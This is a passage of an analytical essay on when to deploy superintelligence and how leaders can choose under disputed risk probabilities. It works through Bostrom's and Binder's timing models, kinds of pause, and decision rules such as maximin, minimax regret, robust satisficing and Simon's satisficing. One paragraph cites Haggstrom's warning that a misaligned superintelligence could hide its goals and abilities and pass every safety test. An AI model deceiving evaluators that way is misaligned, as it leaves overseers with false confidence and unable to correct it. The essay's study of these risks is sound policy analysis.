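The assumptions hardly matter when safety improves quickly. But when it improves by only 1% a year, a modest discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. The assumed gain in lifespan matters even more. If superintelligence gives people 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, the best wait under the basic formula is about 20 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 74 years when it falls by 1%. A leader told that a model favours an immediate launch should first ask how long people are assumed to live afterwards.

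The model also assumes that only superintelligence could lower the death rate much. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI produced a treatment for ageing, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that the best delay would then be longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

### Pausing after the system exists

Safety research probably won't proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years, which ends when progress slows to 5% a year.

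At these rates, the benefit of a lead over rivals depends heavily on when a company uses it. Suppose the lead is seven months and the risk starts at 50%. If the company uses the lead early, while the risk is falling by 10% a year, the risk ends up at about 47%. If it saves the lead until the system exists, the risk falls to about 32%. Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sums up his advice to move quickly until the system exists and then be ready to slow down.

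The advice to pause for tests before deployment is better supported than the advice to hurry towards the system. Many people who disagree about everything else could accept such a pause. The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress happening, and the 70% is an assumption that nobody has measured. If the burst doesn't happen, a company that hurried will have a dangerous system, less preparation and probably impatient investors.

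The pause can also produce evidence, which gives it option value. In another version of the model, the new system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a further fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its risk at that moment. At the rapid initial rate, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk is 40%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%.

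With such tests, the best plan is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than fix a launch date in advance. In the scenario described above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead of 5% in the five-year phase, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Both changes are improvements by the model's measure, because the launch date can depend on how safe the system looks.

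Waiting for better evidence helps only if there are tests that a dangerous system tends to fail. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals and abilities. Such a system could pass every test, which would give its developers unwarranted confidence. The tests are also useless if the launch date is already fixed, as it may be when a company has promised shareholders a release.

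### Counting humanity's survival instead

Bostrom cites an earlier and simpler model by Binder (2021), *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Binder's decision-maker wants only to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with a superintelligence that shares humanity's aims. Unlike Bostrom's, it does not count anyone's years of life. Delay is risky because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first.

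Let m be the yearly chance of such a disaster. A short delay raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, at the rate kp, and it exposes humanity to the background danger at the rate m. Waiting pays while kp is greater than m(1 − p), so the time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

p = m / (k + m)

This is Bostrom's formula with deaths after the launch set to zero, but m is now much smaller because most people die of causes that do not threaten humanity as a whole. With a background danger of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch only when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, four times the 9.4 years in Bostrom's model.

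A government may have a larger m than humanity does, because a war could destroy its country and leave most of the world alive. If it puts that danger at 1% a year, launching is in its own interest once the AI risk falls to about 9%. Publishing safety research could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, by prompting a launch when everyone would otherwise have kept waiting. Suppose researchers publish a technique that reduces the risk from 15% to 5%. The government would have waited at 15%, but it launches at 5%, which is still five times too high for humanity as a whole. The same technique would save lives if the government was going to launch anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to.

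### Whose lives and wishes count

The gap between 9 and 38 years comes from a moral choice. Bostrom's calculation uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of particular people, here those who already exist. Haggstrom objects that this leaves out everyone who might live later. He adds that it also leaves out most of what living people want, since many care about their descendants and would find a 20% chance of killing everybody outrageous, whatever the reward.

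Bostrom replied to similar criticism from readers that this is not the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and he wanted to find out what it implies on its own. He also argues that love for children, which favours delay, roughly balances love for parents and grandparents, which favours speed. That may be true among the living, but the argument doesn't account for people who have not been born.

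Even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The reader who found the mistake in the table also considered people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, selfish people do best to wait 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up 10% would wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008 years. The longer wait lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. A head of government who feels any duty to the country's future citizens therefore has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's tables suggest, if waiting is possible.

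Haggstrom also asks who has agreed to the gamble. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. Bostrom replied to a related complaint that one can work out how each choice would affect different interests without taking a position on who should choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company launching on the basis of the result without asking anyone, and a powerful actor is the kind of reader who might use it that way.

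### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

Both models depend on k, which nobody can measure. Researchers can count the flaws they have fixed, but that count doesn't show how much less likely a catastrophe has become. Opinions differ widely on both k and the starting risk.

A leader can at least work out how much a wrong guess would lose. For example, in Bostrom's basic model with a starting risk of 50%, advisers might disagree about whether safety work cuts the risk by 10% or by 1% a year. If the 10% figure is right, waiting 9.4 years adds about 210 years of life on average. If the 1% figure is right, waiting that long loses about 88 years, because many people die during the wait and the risk falls only to about 46%. Waiting is therefore the better bet if the leader thinks the 10% figure has more than about a 30% chance of being right (88 / (88 + 210)).

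The leader also doesn't have to commit to waiting the full 9.4 years. After a year or two of well-funded safety work, the advisers should have a better idea of how fast safety is improving, and the leader can stop waiting if there is no progress. Some methods limit the loss however fast safety improves, and these belong with the rules that governments set before a crisis.

However, slow progress is a strange reason to give up on waiting. If a model counts only people alive today, failed safety research favors launching sooner, because people die during the wait. In Binder's model, safety work that cuts the risk by only 1% a year still justifies waiting until the risk is about 9%, which would take about 170 years from a starting risk of 50%. Leaders who value humanity's survival would do better to look for ways to speed up the research than to argue about the launch date.

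### Advice that renews itself

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suspected that the launch of superintelligence would never come. If the model's recommended wait is three years and people run it again a year later, the result might again be three years, because the calculation includes only people alive at the time.

The formula sets a level of risk rather than a date, so the remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls. After one year of the 9.4-year wait, the risk has fallen from 50% to 45% and 8.4 years remain. The wait would be 9.4 years again only if the estimated risk hadn't changed. In that case, the safety work has achieved less than people expected, and they should revise k as well as the date.

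People may still keep postponing for reasons the formula leaves out. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but at each moment finds the water too cold. The people in charge may also tend to be fairly young and healthy, and so have less to lose from another delay than the old and the sick. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about it happening under a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion. A leader could guard against endless postponement by writing down at the start what level of risk would be low enough, what evidence would show it, and how much progress to expect by the first review.

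The opposite failure seems more likely while companies are racing. A developer that has written down a level of 5% may persuade itself at 15% that its estimate was too cautious. An outside body that assesses the evidence would make that harder.

### When a pause does harm

The calculations so far assume that a leader can simply choose to delay. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could make matters worse. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later one that they need. Work may move to less careful countries, into secret programmes, or, if the pause exempts national security, into military laboratories. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. Enforcement could require powers that a government later abuses, and a temporary ban could become permanent, which would itself be a lock-in.

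Readers replied that several of these are failures to achieve a pause. A complete pause would also cover new chips and algorithms and have no fixed end date, so it need not end in a sudden leap. That is right, but a leader has to choose among the pauses that are actually available, and an incomplete one is easier to get. The harm from a pause would also have to be quite large to outweigh the benefit. In the 10% example, waiting 9.4 years should reduce the risk to 19%. The wait would still give people alive today more years than an immediate launch would, unless the pause did enough damage to raise the final risk above about 38%.

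How a pause comes about affects which of these harms are likely. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement powers and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. This is also the shortest kind of pause, because a company with a lead of a few months cannot pause alone for 9.4 years, or even for the 1.3 years in his later scenario. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of militarisation and bureaucracy. An international ban leaves fewer ways around it but is the most likely to become permanent.

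He also describes a more limited agreement for a close race between the United States and China. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. This could give the two governments more time than either company's lead allows, and the fixed period makes it easier to end than a general ban. Negotiators would need to prepare most of it in advance, because designing inspections after the dangerous system exists would use up the months when safety work could achieve the most.

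## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

If a leader has to act before the evidence is in, the advisers will probably disagree about how likely the dangers are. One may put the chance of a disaster at 5% and another at 30%, and an hour of argument is unlikely to resolve the difference. The leader then needs a decision rule that can cope with the disagreement. Several are in common use, and they can favour different options even when everyone agrees on what each option would lead to.

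### Four rules applied to one choice

Suppose a company has a new model that may be dangerous. The government can halt work on it for a year, order a one-month pause for tests, or let the company continue. Its advisers agree on how good or bad each option would be in three possible states of the world. The figures are invented, and a result of −100 is ten times as bad as −10.

| Option | Severe danger | Moderate danger | No danger |
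|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for a year | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Pause for a month, with tests | −50 | −15 | −10 |
| Continue | −100 | −20 | 0 |

Before using any rule, the group can remove dominated options. An option is dominated if another option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. For example, the group would remove a one-month pause without tests that scored −60, −20 and −10, because the pause with tests is never worse. Almost all researchers accept this step, according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025). It doesn't remove any of the three options in the table, since each is the best in one state.

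Expected value, which picks the option with the best probability-weighted average, is the only one of the four rules that needs a probability for each state. If the chances of severe, moderate and no danger are 5%, 15% and 80%, continuing scores:

0.05 × (−100) + 0.15 × (−20) + 0.80 × 0 = −8

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, ignores probabilities and takes the option with the best worst case. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested minimax regret. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same state:

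regret of an option in a state = best result in that state − the option's result

Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Robust satisficing sets a minimum acceptable value, here −50, and selects the option that meets it in the most states.

| Option | Worst result | Regret if danger is severe, moderate, absent | Largest regret | Expected value | States at −50 or better |
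|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −30 | 0, 15, 30 | 30 | −30 | 3 |
| Pause | −50 | 20, 0, 10 | 20 | −12.75 | 3 |
| Continue | −100 | 70, 5, 0 | 70 | −8 | 2 |

Maximin leads to the halt, minimax regret to the pause, and expected value to continuing. The floor of −50 rules out continuing but allows both the halt and the pause, so the group needs another way to choose between them, such as a second criterion or drawing lots.

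The result of robust satisficing also depends heavily on the floor. The halt wins with a floor of −40, the pause with −15, and continuing with −5. A group should therefore agree on the floor before filling in the table.

Dominitz and Manski point out that, in decision theory, none of these rules counts as more intelligent than the others. Some can still be more sensible than others in a given case. A decision maker using maximin would choose the halt even if the chance of severe danger were one in a billion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative.

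### When the disagreement changes the answer

Like any other unknown, a disputed probability is pivotal only if it changes which option is best. Let s be the chance of severe danger and m the chance of moderate danger. Compared with the pause, continuing does 10 better if there is no danger, 5 worse if the danger is moderate and 50 worse if it is severe. It therefore has the higher expected value only if:

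10(1 − s − m) > 50s + 5m, which means 12s + 3m < 2

If the probability of moderate danger (m) stays at 15%, continuing is the best option until the probability of severe danger (s) exceeds about 13%. The pause is then best until s reaches about 48%, and the halt is best above that. Advisers who put s at 1% and 10% should both favour continuing, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before choosing. If their estimates are 5% and 30%, the first should favour continuing and the second the pause. The choice is much less sensitive to m. With s at 5%, m would have to rise from 15% to about 47% to change the best option.

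Real disagreements about AI are wider than this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the AI experts estimated 12% or more. Among "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, the median was 0.38%.

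Those estimates cover decades, so they can't simply stand for the risk from one model, but they show how the stakes affect whether disagreement about probability matters. Continuing is the best option in the table whichever of the three we use as the chance of severe danger. But extinction would be far worse than −100. Suppose that under severe danger the pause scores −500 and continuing scores −1,000, while the halt still scores −30. Then continuing is best at 0.38%, the pause at 3% and the halt at 12%. Advisers who cannot agree on the probability should therefore check how bad they think the worst case is, because that determines whether their disagreement affects the choice.

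### What goes into the table

All of these rules depend on which states the group lists. If ministers drop severe danger as far-fetched, minimax regret switches from the pause to continuing, and maximin switches from the halt to the pause. Adding a state can change the choice too. Suppose the group adds one in which a careless rival takes the lead if the company holds back. In that state, the halt scores −120, the pause −60 and continuing −40. The pause now has the best worst case, so maximin picks it.

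Dominitz and Manski describe two opposite mistakes in listing possible states of the world. People with "incredible certitude" exclude states without good reason, while a nihilist includes so many that the available evidence no longer matters. Dominitz and Manski offer no formula for a realistic list. Rules that ignore probabilities give a far-fetched state as much influence as a likely one, so a leader can at least ask who would object to each omission before using such a rule.

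Minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a permanent shutdown to the original table, scoring −10, −40 and −60. Its largest regret is 60, so the rule would never pick it. But it raises the best available result under severe danger from −30 to −10, which increases the pause's largest regret from 20 to 40. The halt's largest regret stays at 30, so minimax regret now picks the halt. An adviser who wants a halt could therefore get it selected by proposing a more extreme option that nobody will accept.

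### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000 for problems with far too many possible futures to list in a small table. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain the method using an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two.

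The analysts built a simulated economy in which many different people and firms decide what energy to use. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain factor. There were too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent them. The analysts then found the five factors that mattered most to the decision, varied those and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting future. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies offered large returns to scale or people could learn about them by adopting them.

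As with the Thames flood wall, the analysts then look for futures in which the recommended policy fails, redesign it and test it again. In the AI example, they might find that the pause does badly under severe danger because it ends after a month regardless of the test results. The government could fix this by extending the pause automatically if the model fails the tests. If that raises the pause's result under severe danger from −50 to −35, its largest regret falls from 20 to 10, and it meets a floor of −40 that it missed before. In the next round, the analysts would look for ways the revised policy could fail, such as a dangerous model passing the tests.

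Repairing the pause option may help more than ranking the options, because a decision rule can only choose among the options people give it. But the repair doesn't settle every dispute. If the probability of severe danger is 5%, continuing still has a higher expected value (−8) than the repaired pause (−12).

RAND's *Expert Insights* lists water supply, energy and coastal protection among the method's uses. Climate researchers also use parts of the method. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranked policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures from published work, which favoured faster emissions cuts. For AI, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends stress-testing strategies across hundreds of futures, and *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands.

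AI is harder to simulate this way than energy use. Robalino and Lempert could set the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide at 280 parts per million and use published estimates of how energy costs affect growth. Nobody has comparable data on how fast AI systems would improve their successors. Running ten thousand simulated futures also won't show what happens when people can't switch a system off if every one of those futures assumes they can.

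Lempert makes large claims for methods of this kind. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when everyone is sure to be surprised. He thinks that examining many models with the people affected can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, Lempert (2025) urges experts to look for policies that will turn out well whatever happens.

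No such policy exists in the table above, because every option loses at least 30 under severe danger. The claim about trust is more plausible, since people who disagree about the future can still test the same plan together. But Mogensen and Thorstad note that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of decisions made with it. The studies they found are about how decision-makers use and perceive the tools.

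### What survives when only hours are left

An emergency committee can't build and check a simulation of this kind in an afternoon. If analysts have one ready, they can rerun it with the latest figures within hours, but it may leave out whatever caused the crisis.

Without a model, the group can still do one round by hand. It writes down five or six futures that would hurt the preferred plan in different ways, gives every option a rough score in each, finds the future in which the plan does worst, and changes the plan. A premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, is a quick way to find harmful futures. The exercise can fit into an hour if the group has already narrowed its options to three or four.

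The main loss is breadth, because people in a hurry tend to imagine one dramatic failure at a time. Running thousands of combinations on a computer can reveal a future in which two ordinary problems coincide, such as a delay at the testing laboratory and an early release by a rival. A committee working by hand also can't find out much about what other governments and companies would do. Mengesha argues that organisations which disagree about probabilities can still tell one another in advance how they would respond. Otherwise, they will have that conversation for the first time during the crisis.

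### Whether robust satisficing hides probabilities

People often turn to robust satisficing because they distrust probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the rule relies on them anyway.

The table with the careless rival added shows the difficulty. With a floor of −50, the halt and the pause pass in every state except the one with the rival, and continuing passes in every state except severe danger, so each option passes in three of the four states. If the analysts split severe danger into cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, each keeping the original scores, the halt and the pause pass in four of the five states and continuing in only three. If they instead split the rival into a Chinese one and an American one, continuing passes in four and the halt and the pause in only three.

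Both versions contain the same dangers under different labels. Counting states treats each one as equally likely, so splitting a danger into two states doubles its weight. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that their measure of robustness was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities and valuing every acceptable outcome at 1 and every other outcome at 0.

Analysts can also count probability assignments instead of states. They collect every assignment that the evidence allows and count how many give an option an acceptable expected value. But saying that an option passes under "more" assignments requires a way to measure how many there are, and that measure looks like a probability of probabilities. Savage objected that such second-order probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. A minister who thinks the adviser who estimates 5% and the adviser who estimates 30% are equally likely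 to be right is in effect using a precise probability of 17.5%.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the measure is a probability only if exactly one of the assignments is correct. The philosopher James Joyce holds that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, even a perfectly rational person would not assign a precise probability. On that view, the right response is the whole range from 5% to 30%, and no single figure within it is correct, so measuring how much of the range supports an option isn't the same as estimating which figure is correct.

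They aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade. Researchers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails if analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. Most studies that use Robust Decision Making do count them, so the reply protects only a less common version of the rule. Analysts who use the common version should explain why they divided the futures as they did, just as a forecaster should explain a probability.

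### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge concerns the word "satisficing". Stopping at the first good option saves effort when people search through options one at a time, but this defence of satisficing doesn't apply here because all the options are in view. An analyst who wants robustness could count the probability assignments under which each option is best, a rule Starr proposed in the 1960s.

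Suppose every way of dividing 100% probability among the three original states counts equally. The pause then has the highest expected value under about 60% of the assignments, the halt under 29% and continuing under 11%, so Starr's rule picks the pause. Now suppose officials propose three almost identical pauses, each slightly better than the other two under a third of the assignments that favour pausing. Each pause is then best under only about 20% of all assignments, so the rule picks the halt, which is still best under 29%.

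Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. Under Starr's rule, each probability assignment counts as one vote for the option it ranks highest. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. The pause meets a floor of −25 on expected value under about 55% of the assignments, continuing meets it under 30%, and the halt meets it under none. Three near-copies of the pause would each also meet it under about 55%, so adding them doesn't help the halt. This matters because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

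The protection works only if the floor stays fixed when options are added or removed. Robust Decision Making usually measures success by regret, which can change with the list of options, as in the permanent shutdown example. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding vote-splitting. They add that regret is a poor guide to catastrophe, because if runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, no choice would have caused any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

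One weakness of a fixed floor is that it treats −51 and −1,000 as the same failure. Where extinction is possible, the group could set a second, lower floor and reject any option that crosses it. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may be better than plurality voting without being the best method. They say the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule is that other voting methods need no "good enough" line.

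### The case for rough probabilities

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't fix precise probabilities, but he would still use expected value. His advice, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, is to "do your best with probabilities and values". One argument for this is that a choice often implies a probability even if nobody states one. A government that orders the pause in the original table, with moderate danger at 15%, is acting as an expected-value maximiser would if the chance of severe danger were at least 13%. Stating the probability lets other people challenge it.

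Mogensen and Thorstad's main worry about this approach is that the best option on one guess may do terribly on another that the evidence also allows. In the table, if the adviser at 5% is right, pausing loses 4.75 in expected value compared with continuing. If the adviser at 30% is right, continuing loses 10.25 compared with pausing. Pausing is therefore better if the leader gives the second adviser more than about a 32% chance of being right. A leader using expected value can take the pessimist seriously in this way, but has to decide how much weight the pessimist deserves.

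Track records might supply that weight. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that numerical forecasts show over time who predicts AI progress well, and that they work alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that track records are almost useless for measuring skill at judging very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

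That is a strong objection to using forecasters' track records to choose between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of extinction. It is much weaker for questions such as whether attackers will use a new model against a power company within three months, because forecasters can make many comparable predictions and soon learn the results. A leader can use numbers with more confidence for such questions, but should vary the figure for extinction to test how much the decision depends on it.

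In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that policymakers may not even know whether a policy will help or harm. They think, for example, that limiting who can obtain powerful AI could make catastrophe more likely. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

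Early-warning systems and other no-regret actions may meet that standard, but none of the three options in the table does. The halt leads to a loss of 30 if there is no danger, and continuing could lead to a loss of 100 if the danger is severe. Letting the company continue also depends on the controversial belief that the danger is small enough to accept.

If all the probabilities the advisers can defend lie on the same side of the threshold, expected value gives the same answer whichever one the leader uses. If they lie on both sides and nobody can justify a weighting, minimax regret or a fixed floor is a reasonable alternative. The leader should choose the rule before seeing which option it favours, because three ministers who wanted different options could each find a respectable rule to support their choice.

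## Taking the first option that is good enough

The rules in the last section compare options that are already in a table. In a crisis, options may instead arrive one at a time, or officials may have to invent them, and harm can grow while they examine each one. The leader also has to decide when to stop looking. One way to do this is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level.

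### Simon's procedure

The economist Herbert Simon thought that most theories of rational choice demanded knowledge and calculation that nobody has. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described a simpler procedure, which he named satisficing the following year:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine the options one at a time, in some order.
3. Take the first option that meets the level, and stop.
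4. If none does, lower the level or look for more options.

Taking the first option that is good enough saves effort because the decision-maker only has to judge whether each option passes or fails. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each side gives about 10²⁴ possible sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he was searching for a good move instead of the best one.

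Taking the first option that is good enough also works when people can't put everything they care about on one scale. A cabinet could set a maximum cost for a plan and a maximum risk of a deadly attack, without agreeing how much money a life is worth. Simon suggested the same approach for groups, where a plan passes if every member finds it acceptable.

A satisficer and an optimiser who counts the cost of searching can behave identically, since both stop at the first option above some threshold, but they set the threshold differently. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, contrasts his approach with George Stigler's 1961 theory of shopping for a used car, in which buyers search until the expected gain from another look no longer exceeds its cost. Buyers have to estimate both to apply that theory. A satisficer bases the threshold on need or experience and adjusts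 it while searching. Simon argued that people who find a choice too complex to optimise will not manage to optimise the search for options either.

He acknowledged that a level corrected in this way might eventually match the optimiser's threshold. But a government deciding only once about a dangerous model can't correct its level over time, so it matters more to start with a sensible one.

The simulation by Payne and colleagues showed that satisficing is a poor choice when the full list of options is available from the start and time is very short.

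### Setting the level when looking is costly

Suppose the quality of options is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and examining each one costs 0.02, perhaps because an attack continues in the meantime. Let r be the aspiration level. The next option beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − r)/2 on average. Another look is therefore worth its cost until:

(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, which means (1 − r)² = 0.04 and r = 0.8

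One option in five meets an acceptance level of 0.8, so the search takes five looks on average, which subtracts 0.10 from the value of the result. The accepted option is worth 0.90 on average, leaving 0.80 after searching. If each look subtracted four times as much, the best acceptance level would be 0.6 and the search would take 2.5 looks on average.

A leader will rarely know these numbers, so it is useful to see how much a wrong level loses. With a cost of 0.02 per look, the results are:

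| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average quality accepted | Quality minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

Setting the level 0.1 too high loses as much as setting it 0.2 too low, and the loss grows quickly as the level rises further. If the harm from delay is fairly well known but the range of options is not, it is safer to set the level slightly too low than slightly too high. This holds only if the worst result of a low level is a mediocre plan. If options below some quality lead to catastrophe, the level can't go below that quality, however much harm the delay does.

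### Setting the level against a deadline

Some options are available only for a short time. A rival may offer a joint pause that is open only until its next cabinet meeting, or a company may offer to suspend a model only if the government answers today. Simon analysed this kind of choice with the example of selling a house, where the owner must accept or refuse each day's best offer before seeing the next. The right minimum price on any day is what the owner can expect to get by waiting for later offers. If the house must be sold by a certain day, the owner can find each day's minimum by working backwards from that day.

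Suppose a leader sees five options one at a time, each with a quality between 0 and 1. Looking at another option carries no penalty, but the leader cannot go back to an earlier one. A leader who rejects the first four must take the fifth, whose quality will average 0.5, so the fourth is worth taking only if it is better than 0.5.

For the earlier options, let v be the average result from carrying on. The next option falls short of v with probability v, in which case the leader carries on and gets v on average. With probability 1 − v it exceeds v, and it then averages (1 + v)/2. The value of having that option still to come is:

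v × v + (1 − v)(1 + v)/2 = (1 + v²)/2

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.625, 0.695, 0.742 and finally 0.775, which is the average result of the whole search.

| Option | Take it if its quality is at least | Chance that the search gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 100% |
| Second | 0.70 | 74% |
| Third | 0.63 | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 32% |
| Fifth | Anything | 16% |

The level falls only because fewer chances remain. A leader who could go back to earlier options would look at all five and take the best, which would average 0.83.

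In about one search in six, the leader has to take the fifth option, however bad it is. A prepared fallback removes that danger. If the government already has a plan worth 0.6 that it can carry out alone at the last minute, it should refuse any option worth less than 0.6, even the last one. With this fallback, the minimum value for accepting the first option rises to 0.79, and the average result rises to 0.82.

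Simon did not expect real sellers to do these calculations. He thought they would decide on a price at which they could certainly sell by the last day, start by asking for much more, and adjust as they saw what buyers offered.

The well-known 37% rule is for maximizing the chance of getting the very best option, rather than finding one that is good enough. It applies when options arrive in random order and the decision-maker can't go back to earlier ones and can only rank each new option against them. The rule is to let the first 37% go by and then take the next option that beats all of them. With a long list, this finds the best option about 37% of the time. With five options, it means skipping two, and it succeeds 43% of the time.

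Under this rule, choosing the second-best option counts as a failure. If the best option was among the two skipped, which happens 40% of the time, the leader ends up with the fifth, whatever its quality. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average result is only 0.63, compared with 0.775 for the falling levels. A leader who can tell whether a plan is acceptable on its own has no reason to automatically reject the first two.

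### When nobody can foresee the distant effects

The threshold for "good enough" has to apply to some set of effects, and the effects that matter most may be ones nobody can predict. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the view that most of an option's expected value usually comes from its effects on the far future. If so, people seem unable to make even ordinary choices rationally, because they don't know whether the distant effects are good or bad, and working them out would take far longer than they have.

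Gathering more evidence takes more effort and can have unknown distant effects. Rules that work with a range of probabilities also do badly when the range is very wide. One such rule permits any action that is best under at least one probability assignment in the range, so with a very wide range it would permit almost any action.

Thorstad and Mogensen propose asking how people should decide, because that can be clear even when it is unclear what they should do. They defend heuristics, or simplified procedures, for two main reasons. One is that a better decision may not be worth the extra effort. The other is that using more information can make predictions worse, even if it costs nothing. The expected error of a statistical model has three parts:

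expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in the same direction each time. Variance is how much its predictions change when analysts fit it to different data. Adding more factors usually reduces bias but raises variance, because the model starts to fit chance patterns in the data. Leaving aside irreducible error, a model's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. A simple model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 4 has an error of 13, while a more detailed one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 25 has an error of 26.

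Forecasts of the far future are especially prone to this problem because they need many factors and assumptions, and nobody can check them against results. Not being able to check them also weakens the argument for ignoring distant effects. Researchers showed that simple rules can beat complex ones in tasks such as predicting tennis matches, where they could look up who won, but nobody can run the same test on decisions whose effects take centuries to appear.

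A head of government also cannot use this argument as a reason to ignore the long term. Thorstad and Mogensen compare three cases. People deciding whether to get out of bed should choose quickly and consider only the near future. People with $500 to give away should leave the choice to a better-equipped organisation if they can, and otherwise compare the options briefly. But people with a billion dollars should gather substantial evidence and model in detail the long-term effects of projects meant to shape the far future.

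Decisions about transformative AI are much closer to the billion-dollar case. An hour's deadline makes a simple procedure more reasonable because there is no time for detailed modelling, but the stakes are just as high, which is a reason to do the modelling beforehand. We also aren't clueless about every distant effect. A government may have no idea how open publication of a model will affect politics in 2100, but still know that nobody will be able to recall the copies, and its uncertainty about politics is no reason to ignore that.

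### Why a good-enough future might lose most of the value

Satisficing works well if options that are just good enough are nearly as good as the best. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-written with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that this may not hold for the future as a whole. If so, a society that settled for a future it found good enough could miss out on nearly all the value it might have achieved.

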